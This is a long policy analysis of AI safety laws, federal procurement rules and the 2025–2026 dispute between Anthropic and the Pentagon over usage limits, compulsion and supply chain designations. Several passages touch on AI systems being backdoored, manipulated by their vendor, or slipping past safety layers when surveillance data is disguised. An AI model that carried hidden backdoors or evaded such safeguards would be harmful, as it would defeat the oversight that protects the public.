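| After a serious incident | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Report within 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Report without undue delay |
| Highest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation; $1,000 a day for a missing statement | 3 percent of turnover, here $60 million |

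The company owes nothing under Executive Order 14110, which Trump rescinded, or SB 1047, which never became law. California's maximum penalty is $1 million, which the company takes in every five hours or less. Under SB 1047, a first violation that caused harm could have cost at least $10 million, even if the model had only just passed the bill's $100 million cost threshold. Penalties for several violations could add up under any of these laws, and a public lawsuit would do other damage. Still, a company this size would have far more reason to fear EU penalties than California's.

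SB 1047 would have required a company to report the theft of a model's weights to the attorney general within 72 hours if the theft clearly made a critical harm more likely. Current laws in California and New York count a theft as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury, so the company might not have to report it to either state until someone was hurt.

### Customers and use limits

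None of these laws or orders requires a developer to serve a particular customer or drop a restriction on use. California and New York require the transparency report to list any "generally applicable" restrictions on a model's use, but do not limit what those restrictions may be. A developer would probably not need to list special terms for one customer, such as those Anthropic negotiated with the Pentagon.

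An early draft of SB 1047 came closest to regulating sales. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), an analysis of the March 2024 version, describes a rule requiring developers that sold access to their models to publish uniform prices and not discriminate unlawfully in price or access. That would have restricted a developer's freedom to choose its customers. But the rule was subject to the developer's terms of service, so a buyer who refused to accept a ban on surveillance in those terms would have had little basis for a complaint. The bill that passed contained no such rule.

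SB 1047 would have voided contract clauses that shifted a developer's liability under the bill onto its customers. SB 53 forbids agreements that stop certain safety employees from reporting serious dangers to the authorities. Both provisions prevent companies from using contracts to avoid the law, but neither gives customers a right to use a model for something the company prohibits.

If anything, oversight encourages developers to add limits. A company that must reduce the risk of biological attacks may well prohibit customers from doing certain biology with its model. Under Article 93 of the AI Act, European officials can go further and require a company to restrict or withdraw a model. This is real power over what a company sells, and a regulator could abuse it. But it lets officials stop a company from selling a product, whereas the Pentagon wanted Anthropic to supply a use that the company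 had refused.

A conflict could still arise if a company wrote a use limit into its SB 53 framework and a federal agency then demanded a contract without it. The company would ordinarily have to follow its framework, but SB 53 does not apply where it strictly conflicts with the terms of a federal contract, and its definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful activity of the federal government. SB 1047 would also have yielded to conflicting federal contracts, but only for the work they covered, so a developer with a Pentagon contract would still have had to follow the rules in its other work. New York's act also excludes lawful federal activity from its definition of risk but has no clause on federal contracts. By the end of 2025, lawmakers had largely kept military use out of their oversight laws, so a vendor that wanted to limit it had to rely on its contract.

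### The case for oversight, and the objections

A developer and its customer can agree on how much risk to accept for themselves, but the worst harms can fall on people who never agreed to the contract, such as those killed in an AI-assisted biological attack. California's legislature listed such attacks, AI-enabled hacking and loss of control among its reasons for passing SB 53.

Secrecy is another reason for oversight, because developers learn about their models' dangers from internal research that outsiders rarely see. The legislature acknowledged that the major developers already published safety frameworks voluntarily, but found that not all of them reported consistently or fully enough to protect the public. Supporters also worried about racing. If one company spends three months on safety tests and its rival doesn't, the careful company may lose the market. A rule for both reduces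 that disadvantage, at least among companies the rule can reach. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (Carvão, Adler and colleagues, 2026) lists harms to outsiders, unequal information and failures of coordination among the standard reasons for regulating any market, so the argument for oversight does not depend on AI being unlike every other technology.

Newsom, who vetoed SB 1047, wanted rules to wait for better evidence about what AI systems could do. Nathan Calvin of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which co-sponsored the bill, replied in a California State Senate press release that catastrophic threats might materialise quickly, and called the veto an "unnecessary and dangerous gamble". SB 53 is a sensible compromise between the two positions, because the reports it requires would supply some of the evidence Newsom said was missing.

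A common objection to regulation is capture, in which rules end up serving the companies they govern. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that a few large firms have much more reason to lobby than millions of consumers, each with a small stake. In AI, capture could mean rules so burdensome that only the incumbents can afford to comply. SB 53 addresses this by placing the heavier duties on companies with more than $500 million in revenue. Capture could also mean that incumbents get the rules watered down, and critics have better evidence for this. Andrews reported in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* that New York's final act was weaker than the one its legislature had passed, following pressure from the technology industry. This is a reason to doubt that reporting duties will bind the largest companies very tightly, though it doesn't show that the duties are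 useless.

Others objected that the standards were vague, because it was unclear what would count as an "unreasonable risk" of a catastrophe that has never happened. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz replied in *Guide to SB 1047* that the bill required only reasonable care, the ordinary common-law standard, and that developers would not have to prevent every harm. Judges routinely apply that standard to drivers and doctors, but they can compare a surgeon with thousands of other surgeons, and there are only a handful of frontier developers. SB 53 mostly avoids the problem by letting each company write its own standard, though this also lets a company write a weak one.

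The Trump administration objected in its December 2025 order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, that state AI laws sometimes regulate beyond state borders and interfere with interstate commerce. A developer can hardly train separate models for California and Nevada, so a large state's rules do tend to affect products in other states. The states could reply that the federal government had rescinded its own reporting rules and put no binding ones in their place.

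The objection closest to the later Anthropic dispute was that oversight makes further state control easier. A government that knows who holds the model weights and where to find the largest computers knows where to go to take control. Regulators can also widen their own powers. The European Commission can change the EU's threshold, and New York's new office can add reporting duties. Supporters of SB 1047 seem to have expected this objection, since the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee stressed that only the legislature could change the bill's $100 million cost threshold. Similarly, under SB 53 a state department reviews the definitions every year but can only recommend changes.

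Such limits help, but they do not stop officials from misusing the powers they have. New York put its AI office in the same department that Maria Vullo ran when, according to the National Rifle Association, she offered to overlook insurers' violations if they dropped gun groups. An official who reviews AI companies' reports and writes their rules could offer them similar favours. The federal example is less clear. When Hegseth threatened Anthropic in February 2026, he invoked the Defense Production Act, which Biden had also used to collect safety reports. But Hegseth did not need the reporting rules to make his threat, since Trump had rescinded Biden's order a year earlier and the Act had included the power to compel supply since 1950.

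## The government as buyer asks for all lawful uses, 2025 to February 2026

While California and New York were writing rules for AI developers, the Trump administration was trying to influence AI models through its purchasing. It started with political bias in what models write, and within six months had moved on to the limits that vendors place on military use.

### The order against "woke AI"

President Trump announced the policy on 23 July 2025 in an executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. He complained that developers had built "social agendas" into their models, and gave the example of an image generator that had changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and the Founding Fathers. The only dogma he named was diversity, equity and inclusion. He told agencies to buy only large language models developed according to two principles. The first, "truth-seeking", requires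 a model to answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty. The second, "ideological neutrality", bars developers from deliberately building partisan or ideological judgments into a model's answers, unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

Trump wrote that the federal government should be "hesitant to regulate" how privately sold models work, but that it had an obligation not to buy models that sacrificed accuracy to ideology. Agencies would write the two principles into their contracts. A vendor that broke them and did not fix the problem within a reasonable time could lose the contract and have to pay to remove its model.

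In December 2025, White House budget director Russell Vought told agencies to ask AI vendors for at least four things: the vendor's acceptable use policy, a summary of the model's training, risks and test scores, guides for users, and a way for users to complain about biased answers (Vought, 2025, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*). An agency that wanted more could ask about training methods, content filters, bias tests and the standing instructions a model receives before a user's first question. It could also ask whether the developer had altered the model to comply with any government other than the federal one, which would cover changes made for California or the EU. Vought advised agencies not to demand model weights where possible. By May 2026, the Department of Energy (2026) was telling its contracting staff to include the unbiased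 AI principles in every new solicitation and order for a language model.

One objection is that the government was regulating models' output while calling it procurement. A developer that sells one model to everyone cannot cheaply train a separate one for the government, so conditions on how it develops the federal product may also change the public one. Neutrality is also hard to define. *Trump's executive orders politicize AI*, published by the Washington think tank Brookings, pointed out that President Biden's order on AI had emphasised protection against discrimination, particularly in the government's use of AI, while Trump treated that concern as the bias to be removed. An official who can end a contract over "ideological dogmas" could use that power to punish a developer for answers the administration merely dislikes.

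Vought's rules were much milder than this suggests. A vendor can meet the neutrality principle partly by disclosing the instructions and tests behind its model, and it can give the government's version different instructions without retraining the model. Lawfare, a legal-affairs site, made the opposite complaint, that the guidance let vendors evaluate themselves and effectively exempted existing contracts. Lawfare was more accurate about the guidance as written, since handing over four documents does not change a vendor's product. The conditions also cover only the model the government buys, much as the funding conditions that the Supreme Court has allowed covered only what the government funded. The worry about content is better directed at how a future official might enforce the principles.

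Vought's guidance exempted national security systems but encouraged agencies to apply the principles there too. It also treated a vendor's usage policy as a routine document for buyers to collect, although the Pentagon was by then asking one vendor to give up its policy.

### Anthropic's work for the Pentagon

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude since 2024. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California, the Pentagon's counterintelligence agency gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. In June 2025 Claude received the highest federal cloud-security approvals for unclassified work. In July the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million, and in August the company agreed to supply all three branches of government. Anthropic's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive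 Relief* (2026) states that by March 2026 Claude was reportedly the Pentagon's most widely used frontier model and the only one on its classified systems.

Throughout this period, Anthropic's looser usage policy for Pentagon work banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The dispute began in autumn 2025, when the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a new platform for the department's staff. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every usage restriction and let the department and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of the restrictions but kept these two bans.

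In court, Anthropic stressed that the Pentagon had previously accepted both limits. That helps show that officials had not considered them dangerous, but it doesn't oblige a customer to accept them again. GenAI.mil was also much bigger, since Hegseth wanted it to serve three million civilian and military staff. A department that size has a practical reason to want one set of rules for all its models instead of different prohibitions from each vendor.

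### "Any lawful use" becomes policy

In a memorandum on AI strategy on 9 January 2026, Hegseth extended the demand to every vendor (Department of War, 2026). He wrote that the department must use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". He gave officials 180 days, until 8 July, to put standard "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services.

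In the same paragraph, Hegseth banned models with ideological "tuning" and ordered benchmarks for "model objectivity", extending the theme of Trump's July order to the one department that Vought's guidance had largely left alone. He also combined two unrelated complaints, one about biased models and the other about contractual limits on their use. A model trained to give slanted answers is a worse product for anyone who needs accurate ones, but a contractual ban on surveillance does not change a model's answers. PBS News' *Hegseth warns Anthropic to let the military use company's AI tech* reports that he spoke of military AI that would operate "without ideological constraints that limit lawful military applications" and added that the Pentagon's AI "will not be woke".

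Other parts of the memorandum affect how much protection the word "lawful" offers. Hegseth wanted the newest models used within 30 days of their public release, and told staff to accept that moving too slowly was a greater risk than "imperfect alignment", meaning models that do not quite do what people intend. He also set up a monthly board that could waive requirements not found in statute. Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's rule on autonomous weapons, is department policy, so a defence secretary can rewrite it. If the contract allows any lawful use, the vendor cannot object when the department relaxes its own policy, as long as the new use is legal.

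Still, Hegseth had set the same condition for every supplier, which a buyer is entitled to do. Replacing a company already working in the Pentagon's classified systems would be disruptive, but Amodei repeatedly offered to help the department move off Claude if it decided Anthropic was the wrong vendor.

### The reasons each side gave

From December to early March, Amodei exchanged emails and draft clauses with Emil Michael, the Pentagon's undersecretary for research and engineering and a former Uber executive. The emails later became part of the court record.

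Amodei objected to using Claude in autonomous weapons because he thought it was not good enough. Anthropic had never tested it for lethal autonomous warfare, and a mistake could kill the wrong people. In a public statement on 26 February, quoted by Fortune, he wrote that frontier models were "not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons" and could not be counted on to show the judgment of trained troops.

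By contrast, he objected to mass surveillance largely because he feared Claude would be good at it. Separate records of where people go, what they read online and whom they know may each reveal little, but a model can combine them into a detailed profile of any American. He told Michael that lawmakers had not foreseen how much more surveillance of Americans AI would make possible. He also worried about reliability, since Claude might gather more information about Americans than its user intended.

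On 15 January Amodei assured Michael that Anthropic's proposals came from knowing how its models behaved and were "not second-guessing" the department's expertise. That is a fair description of the weapons limit but a less convincing one of the surveillance limit, where Amodei wanted to rule out things the law allowed. Anthropic also told the court that giving up the limits would "contradict our deeply held values". Michael had some reason to think the company was making policy as well as describing its product.

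Michael responded that the government should have the final say over how it used the technology, according to a person familiar with the talks quoted in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). He said in Fortune's *Emil Michael, the Silicon Valley exec turned Trump official leading the war* (2026) that an AI company could not sell to the department and then refuse to "let it do Department of War things". The Next Web's *The emails that broke Anthropic and the Pentagon apart* (2026) quotes emails in which he called Anthropic's guardrails "just not workable" and offered "one more chance to align on core principles".

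Part of the government's case was practical. "You can't lead tactical ops by exception," a senior Pentagon official told the news site Semafor, whose article *Pentagon's Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks* (Albergotti, 2026) reported both sides' accounts. A commander in the middle of an operation cannot stop to decide whether a task falls within a vendor's definition of "fully autonomous", and the definition is hard to apply when one person supervises dozens of drones. The official also said that the department had to obey American law whatever Anthropic's policy was.

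The Pentagon could also have answered the concern about reliability by pointing out that it and its cloud providers test each new Claude model before operational use, so it could have judged for itself whether Claude was fit to guide a weapon. But the department has told its staff that delay is a greater risk than imperfect alignment, so it may not be a very strict judge. A manufacturer is also entitled to say what it has not tested its product for, as a ladder company does when it prints a maximum load.

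The same official insisted that the dispute had "nothing to do with surveillance and autonomous weapons being used". If so, the Pentagon would have lost little in the short run by accepting the two limits, and Anthropic would have risked little by dropping them. The two sides were mostly arguing about who would decide whether to allow these uses later, when the models were better and someone wanted to use them this way.

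### The telephone call and the raid in Venezuela

Two incidents convinced officials that Anthropic wanted a say in military operations. Michael later said in a court declaration that Anthropic's leaders told him at a meeting on 4 December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its limits. Albergotti described an exchange in early December that was probably the same one. In that account, Michael asked whether Anthropic would refuse to help, because of its ban on autonomous weapons, if hypersonic missiles were heading for the United States and Claude could stop them. People familiar with the administration said Amodei replied that the Pentagon should check with Anthropic during the attack.

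An Anthropic spokesman called this "patently false" and said that every draft the company had proposed would have allowed missile defence. Sources close to Anthropic said it had offered a specific exception for that purpose. The district court later found no evidence that the company had sought control over operations beyond its usage policy.

Both accounts may be partly right. Anthropic could have written an exception for missile defence into its drafts and also offered to consider other exceptions by phone. The company would have meant that offer as flexibility, but an officer could easily hear it as a requirement to ask permission. Michael had a real problem to solve whichever account is correct, because a written exception for missile defence would not cover an emergency that neither side foresaw.

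Anthropic referred at different times to fully autonomous weapons and to "lethal autonomous warfare", and the choice of phrase can affect which weapons are covered. An interceptor that destroys an incoming missile without a human decision is a fully autonomous weapon, but if it kills nobody, its use is arguably not "lethal autonomous warfare". Michael rejected any attempt to sort weapons this way, writing that there was "no distinction in our world between weapons that are defensive or offensive".

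The other incident followed the January 2026 operation in which American forces captured Nicolás Maduro, the leader of Venezuela. The military had used Claude during the operation through Palantir, a data-analysis company that supplies the Pentagon. An Anthropic employee asked Palantir how the military had used Claude, and a senior Palantir executive, alarmed because the question sounded like disapproval, reported it to the Pentagon. Anthropic denied having expressed any concern.

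Michael's court declaration describes what seems to be the same event, although he attributed the question to an unnamed Anthropic executive and said it concerned the propriety of the use. The district court could not tell from the government's records whether the person had doubted Claude's abilities, the legality of the operation or something else. The episode is weak evidence of a veto, because Michael identified nothing that Anthropic had done to stop the use, and Amodei had told the department before it acted against the company that he had no objection. Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used Claude, so asking a contractor was one of its few ways to find out whether its terms were being followed. The military, understandably, would not want suppliers asking about secret raids.

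### The last week of February

On 24 February Amodei met Hegseth. According to Anthropic's head of policy, whose account the government did not dispute, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable". But he said the department had many other vendors who had never raised such concerns and who "would never hold any veto power" over it. He did not suggest Claude was insecure. He gave Anthropic until the evening of Friday 27 February to accept "all lawful uses", and threatened to exclude the company or compel it to supply Claude if it refused.

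Before the deadline, the Pentagon sent new contract language that appeared to concede the two limits. According to PPC Land's *Anthropic's CEO drew two red lines*, Amodei said it contained qualifications such as "if the Pentagon deems it appropriate", which would let the Pentagon lift the limits whenever it saw fit. In an email the day before Hegseth moved against the company, Amodei told Michael that the draft seemed to "completely remove our redlines". He also pointed out that American law permits some domestic surveillance, so a promise to stay within the law would not rule it out.

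In his public refusal on 26 February, Amodei accepted that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions. He added that Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation or tried to restrict its technology case by case. This only partly answers the accusation of a veto, because a company that bans a category of use in advance still rules out some missions, even if it does not approve them one at a time. Anthropic's *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* (2026), issued the next day, described the limits as "two exceptions" to lawful use.

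### What the other vendors accepted

Hegseth was right that he had alternatives, though they were not all ready. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had signed a contract to bring its model Grok into classified systems, according to Axios' *Hegseth gives Anthropic until Friday to back down on AI safeguards* (2026), but it was unclear whether Grok could fully replace Claude. One source told Axios that Claude seemed to be ahead of its rivals in several military applications, including offensive hacking. xAI probably accepted any lawful use, because Hegseth had ordered that wording for all AI contracts. The Next Web noted that financial disclosures showed Michael held stock in xAI. The stock gave him a personal interest in a company that stood to gain, though this does not prove that it influenced him.

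Axios reported that Google's Gemini was available for unclassified work, and that a deal for classified use would require Google to allow "all lawful purposes", the terms Anthropic had rejected. The Pentagon was still trying to bring Google into its classified systems on 7 March, when Fortune (2026) covered a podcast interview with Michael.

OpenAI had joined GenAI.mil for unclassified tasks in early February. Michael turned to it for classified work as well, and it agreed to "all lawful purposes" together with a "safety layer", according to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO attacks OpenAI's Pentagon deal as safety theater*. Fortune called the deal similar to Anthropic's previous one. Amodei disagreed strongly, estimating in a memo to his staff that safeguards of this kind were "maybe 20% real and 80% safety theater" in military use, partly because a model lacks information about whether a human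 is involved in what it is doing. The technical point is sound, but his percentages deserve little weight because he was attacking a competitor that had just taken over some of his company's business.

OpenAI's contract gave broad permission, and the company seems to have relied at least partly on safeguards around the model to prevent misuse, whereas Anthropic relied on its contract alone.

### One search under different wordings

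Suppose the Pentagon buys a file from a commercial data broker that records the locations of 50 million American phones every 15 minutes for a year, about 1.75 trillion readings in all. An officer worried about spying asks the model to find every phone that came near a military base more than twice, and to work out where each owner lives, where they work and whom they meet. The search picks out 100,000 phones. One analyst spending an hour on each phone would need about 50 working years, while many copies of a model could finish in days. Suppose also that the department's lawyers consider the purchase and the search legal, and that no court has ruled otherwise.

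The table compares this search with a smaller one in which the officer traces one phone that investigators have linked to a foreign spy. Its entries for the Pentagon's last draft are based on the assumption that the qualification Amodei quoted applied to the ban on surveillance.

| Contract wording | Search of the whole file | Search for one suspect's phone |
|---|---|---|
| "Any lawful use", the Pentagon's standard clause and in substance what it wanted from Google | Permitted | Permitted |
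| Anthropic's two exceptions | Prohibited as mass surveillance | Probably permitted |
| The Pentagon's last draft to Anthropic, as Amodei described it | Permitted if the Pentagon deems it appropriate | Permitted |
| OpenAI's "all lawful purposes" with a safety layer | Permitted by that clause, unless another term or the safety layer prevents it | Permitted by that clause, with the same qualification |

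The standard clause permits any use the law allows, and the customer's own lawyers are the first to decide what that includes. ACLU and CDT (2026), two civil-liberties groups that supported Anthropic in the appeals court, argued that Anthropic's advocacy for limits mattered because the Pentagon and other agencies already collect so much data. One advantage of the clause over a vendor's ban is that if Congress outlawed bulk purchases of location data, the restriction would apply to every supplier's contract at once, and elected legislators would have set it. A Lawfare article that Albergotti cited similarly objected that "a defense secretary and a startup CEO" were settling such terms. Until Congress acts, however, the clause permits whatever older statutes leave open, including searches that used to be impractical because they needed thousands of analysts.

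Anthropic's wording prohibits large searches but is unclear about mid-sized ones. Searching one phone is not mass surveillance and searching 50 million is, but searching the 3,000 phones in a town next to a missile base could be either. The Pentagon could reasonably have asked for a numerical limit or a definition.

The protections could also fail in practice. A model that receives a table of device codes and coordinates may not detect that someone bought the data, or that the devices' owners are American if the analyst has removed the place names, so OpenAI's safety layer might not react. Anthropic's clause would still forbid the search, but the company would probably never learn that it happened.

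## Compulsion threatened and exclusion ordered, February and March 2026

Hegseth's ultimatum of 24 February contained two threats that are hard to reconcile. If Anthropic kept its limits on Claude, he might compel the company to supply the model without them, or cut it off from the Pentagon and everyone who worked with the Pentagon. He cut it off and never tried compulsion, so no court has decided whether a president can use the Defense Production Act to rewrite a company's terms of sale.

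### Priority orders under the Defense Production Act

The Defense Production Act expires unless Congress renews it, and it lapsed in October and November 2025. Congress then revived it and in December extended it to 30 September 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026), so it was in force when Hegseth made his threat. It seems to have stayed in force through the autumn. In August, the Senate Appropriations Committee's draft for a stopgap spending law, *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026), moved the expiry date to 11 December. Trump signed the spending law in September and invoked the Act in October to raise oil production, as Jeyaretnam (2026) reported in *Trump Invokes Defense Production Act to Boost Oil Production*.

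The day after Hegseth made the threat, Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, analysed it in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic* (2026). He took Hegseth to mean Title I of the Act, which contains its powers of compulsion. Biden's reporting rules had instead relied on a Title VII power to obtain information from businesses.

The government uses Title I mostly to get its orders filled first. An official gives an order one of two priority ratings, DO or the higher DX, along with a delivery date and a notice that the supplier must comply. A company that receives a DO order must fill it ahead of its ordinary work if it could not otherwise deliver on time, and a DX order goes ahead of both. If a radar maker needs semiconductors for a rated order, it must put the same rating on its own order to the chip company, so the priority passes down the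 supply chain. Suppliers may not charge more for rated orders than for comparable unrated ones, or impose different terms on them.

A rated order for Claude would have put the Pentagon's requests ahead of other customers' whenever Anthropic was short of computing power. This would not have resolved the Pentagon's complaint, which was not about slow service.

A company can refuse a rated order on several grounds, two of which closely fit this dispute. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Title 15* (2025), it may refuse if the buyer will not meet its "regularly established terms of sale or payment", or if the order is for an item it does not supply or a service it does not perform. It normally has 15 working days to answer a DO order and 10 to answer a DX order, and must give its reasons in writing. The grounds for refusal were the same in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Acceptance and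 rejection of rated orders* (2019).

Anthropic could have argued that its two limits were established terms, since they had been in every version of its policy for Pentagon work. The Pentagon could have answered that a company that rewrites its policy for one agency after another has no established terms. Anthropic has the better argument on these two limits, because it had never changed them for the Pentagon, even though it had changed much else.

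Even so, the grounds for refusal apply only if the company treats its customers alike, and only "unless otherwise directed by Commerce". The commerce secretary works for the president, so the administration could have removed those grounds. Anthropic would then have had to argue that the Act itself did not allow the order.

### Whether Claude without the limits is the same product

Title I also contains powers that officials have used much less. The president can require a company to accept a contract it is capable of performing, and can allocate materials, services and facilities "upon such conditions" as he considers necessary for national defence. During the Korean War, the government used allocation to divide aluminium and copper between military and civilian factories. According to Rozenshtein, James Baker, a former chief judge of the US military's highest appeals court, found that the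 government had barely used the allocation power since.

If the president had ordered Anthropic to supply Claude under an "all lawful uses" term, the government would have argued that this was the same product, with the same weights and abilities, on different terms. It could have added that a power to allocate services on conditions must include a power to set the conditions. Anthropic would have argued that the limits on use are part of the service it sells, and that Claude without them is a different service, which it has never offered.

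If a court accepted Anthropic's description, the government would face another problem, because lawyers disagree about whether the Act can force a company to supply something it does not ordinarily make. Some agencies, including the Federal Emergency Management Agency, believe it can. Baker thought Congress would have clearly said so if it had meant to grant that power. Rozenshtein thought the breadth of the allocation power arguably favoured the government, but quoted another analyst, Charlie Bullock, who considered neither side's argument "a slam dunk".

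The government was probably right that Claude would be the same product without the two limits, since they existed only in the contract. But that does not mean the president can dictate what a customer may do with a product. On the government's reading, he could rewrite almost any term of sale in any industry that matters to defence. Under the major questions doctrine, judges expect Congress to grant a power that large in clear terms. The Supreme Court had recently used the doctrine against the core of Trump's emergency tariffs.

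The government would also have had to explain why it needed the order. Under the Act, the president must find that a material is scarce, critical and essential to national defence, and that the government cannot otherwise meet its needs without seriously disrupting the civilian market, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). The scarcity condition suits copper better than software, because Anthropic can copy a model as often as it likes, although the computers that run it may be scarce. Hegseth had also weakened the case for necessity by telling Amodei that he had many other vendors.

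An order to retrain Claude would have been harder to defend, since a retrained model looks much more like a new product. The government could have pointed out that the Defense Production Act's definition of "services" includes developing critical technology. It would also have had a stronger statute than the FBI had against Apple in 2016, because Congress wrote the Defense Production Act to compel companies, while the FBI relied on the All Writs Act, which was written to fill gaps in court procedure. But Anthropic could have objected that the government was forcing it to express values it rejects, and courts have not settled whether training a model is protected speech.

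A company that defies an order under the Act risks criminal penalties. Rozenshtein expected Anthropic to comply under protest and immediately ask a judge to suspend the order. He also thought Hegseth did not need to win in court if the threat was credible enough to make the company give in. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Threat From Hegseth Faces Democratic Criticism* (2026) quotes Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, complaining that Congress did not intend the Act to help officials "extort American companies".

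Lawfare reported that the administration had apparently dropped the idea by 27 February. In April a House committee voted 41 to 0 for a bill that would let presidents use the priority power only during a declared national emergency, natural disaster or public health emergency. That would make a threat like Hegseth's only somewhat harder to carry out, because the president declares national emergencies himself. By mid-August nobody had introduced a matching bill in the Senate.

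### The two posts of 27 February

Trump posted his order on Truth Social, his social media platform, at 3:47 p.m. on Friday 27 February, before Hegseth's 5 p.m. deadline. He told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, but gave agencies "like the Department of War" six months to phase it out. He wrote that the government would "not do business with them again".

A little over an hour later, Hegseth posted on X that he was directing the Pentagon to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk. He added his own ban, effective immediately, under which no contractor, supplier or partner of the US military could "conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic". Anthropic was to keep serving the Pentagon for up to six months while the department moved to what he called a "more patriotic service".

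Neither man cited any legal authority, as Mortlock, Mosman and Levine (2026) noted in *Anthropic Designated a “Supply Chain Risk”*, a briefing for the law firm Willkie Farr & Gallagher. A president can tell agencies which products he prefers, but barring a company from all federal work is more serious, and the government has established procedures for it. It can suspend or debar a contractor, normally after giving the company notice and a chance to respond. Under the 2018 supply chain law, a council drawn from several agencies can also recommend an order excluding a supplier across the government. The administration had issued no such order against Anthropic by early April, according to the law firm Wiley (2026), in *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*.

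Hegseth's ban on commercial dealings had even less legal basis. The nearest precedent is the "Huawei ban" of 2018, which stopped federal contractors from using certain telecommunications equipment even in their work for private customers. The law firm Venable drew the comparison in *Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Declaration Raises Federal Contractor Concerns* and noted that Congress had explicitly authorised the earlier ban. Congress can therefore restrict contractors' private business, but it had passed no such law about Anthropic.

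### The designations and the order to remove Claude

Hegseth issued the formal designations on Tuesday 3 March under both Section 3252 and Section 4713, and Anthropic received a letter under each the next day.

Congress created the Section 3252 power in 2010 because it worried that a global market in information technology left military networks open to attack. The statute covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system, or secretly add an unwanted function to it. In August the district court held that Anthropic did not fit this definition. National security systems include those used in intelligence, military command and weapons. The defence secretary can exclude a supplier from these systems, whether as main contractor or subcontractor. He can also exclude technology bought for inclusion in such a system, but not equipment that a contractor happens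 to acquire while doing the work.

Before acting, the defense secretary must consult procurement officials and find in writing that the exclusion is necessary to protect national security and that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available. He must also notify committees of Congress. Pentagon rules also require a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence. The statute does not require him to warn the supplier, presumably because Congress had foreign adversaries in mind.

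Hegseth's paperwork followed this outline, but with gaps. He had a joint recommendation from the Pentagon's acquisition chief and its chief information officer, and he wrote to the committees. But the risk analysis behind the recommendation came through the chief information officer. Hegseth stated that no less intrusive measures were available, but the government's files did not describe any that officials had considered. One obvious measure was to end the contract and buy from someone else, which Amodei had offered to help the Pentagon do. The government later conceded that it had made procedural errors.

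The exclusion took effect immediately and had no end date. Anthropic got 30 days to appeal to the same department.

Section 4713 is broader, because the head of any federal agency can use it for that agency's own purchases, and it covers ordinary information technology as well as national security systems. It also gives suppliers more protection. An agency head must normally tell the supplier that an exclusion is under consideration and allow it 30 days to object, but can postpone this step when national security is urgently at stake. In Anthropic's case, the notice and the final determination are both dated 3 March, so the company could not object before the decision. It received the determination only on 19 March. The appeals court nevertheless upheld this exclusion in September.

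On 5 March the Pentagon's chief information officer told its leaders to remove Anthropic's products "from all DoW systems and networks" within 180 days, or by 1 September. Most of this order was within a customer's rights, because the Pentagon can delete software from its own computers without calling the vendor a danger. But the officer also wrote that the prohibition applied to all contracts with defence companies, and told officials to add it to current and future contracts. Any company that sold to the Pentagon now had reason to wonder whether its staff could use Claude at all.

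In court in March, the Justice Department described the Section 3252 designation much more narrowly. According to Wiley, government lawyers said it applied only where Anthropic was a formal subcontractor on a particular Pentagon project. Contractors could still use Claude in their other business, and could even use it under a general licence to write software for a national security system, unless the Pentagon separately told them not to.

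This account differed greatly from Hegseth's post. Suppose an aircraft maker spends $10 million a year on Claude, divided as in the table.

| What the aircraft maker buys from Anthropic | Yearly spending | Section 3252 designation, as the Justice Department described it | Hegseth's post, as written |
|---|---|---|---|
| A subcontract to build Claude into a military command system | $1 million | Forbidden | Forbidden |
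| General licences for engineers who write software for that system | $2 million | Allowed | Forbidden |
| Licences for its civilian airliner business | $7 million | Allowed | Forbidden |
| **Anthropic's loss** | | **$1 million** | **$10 million** |

For almost four weeks contractors had to plan around the post, and many would rather change software than risk their business with the Pentagon. A later concession in court could not bring back customers who had already left.

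### Michael's four-page memorandum

The government's only explanation for the Section 3252 designation was a four-page memorandum by Emil Michael, the under secretary who had negotiated with Amodei. He dated it 2 March, three days after Hegseth announced the decision.

Michael began by writing that AI models are "acutely vulnerable to manipulation". Anthropic might try to disable Claude or change its behaviour during an American military operation, he argued. The model might also "drift", getting worse as Anthropic introduced new data. The Pentagon would be left running "a black box controlled by a hostile party", possibly with hidden biases or backdoors (secret ways in).

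Michael then explained why he considered Anthropic in particular a danger. In his view, the dispute began as a "potentially manageable technical and business negotiation". He wrote that the risk rose when the company insisted on terms that would constrain the Pentagon more than the law did. It rose again when Anthropic asked for what he described as an approval role in operational decisions, because waiting for a vendor's approval could endanger a mission. In the last weeks of the talks, he wrote, Anthropic exploited the Pentagon's good faith for its own public relations and grew "increasingly hostile" in the press while private negotiations continued. Finally, by his account, its leaders questioned a use of Claude during active military operations that an existing contract clearly permitted.

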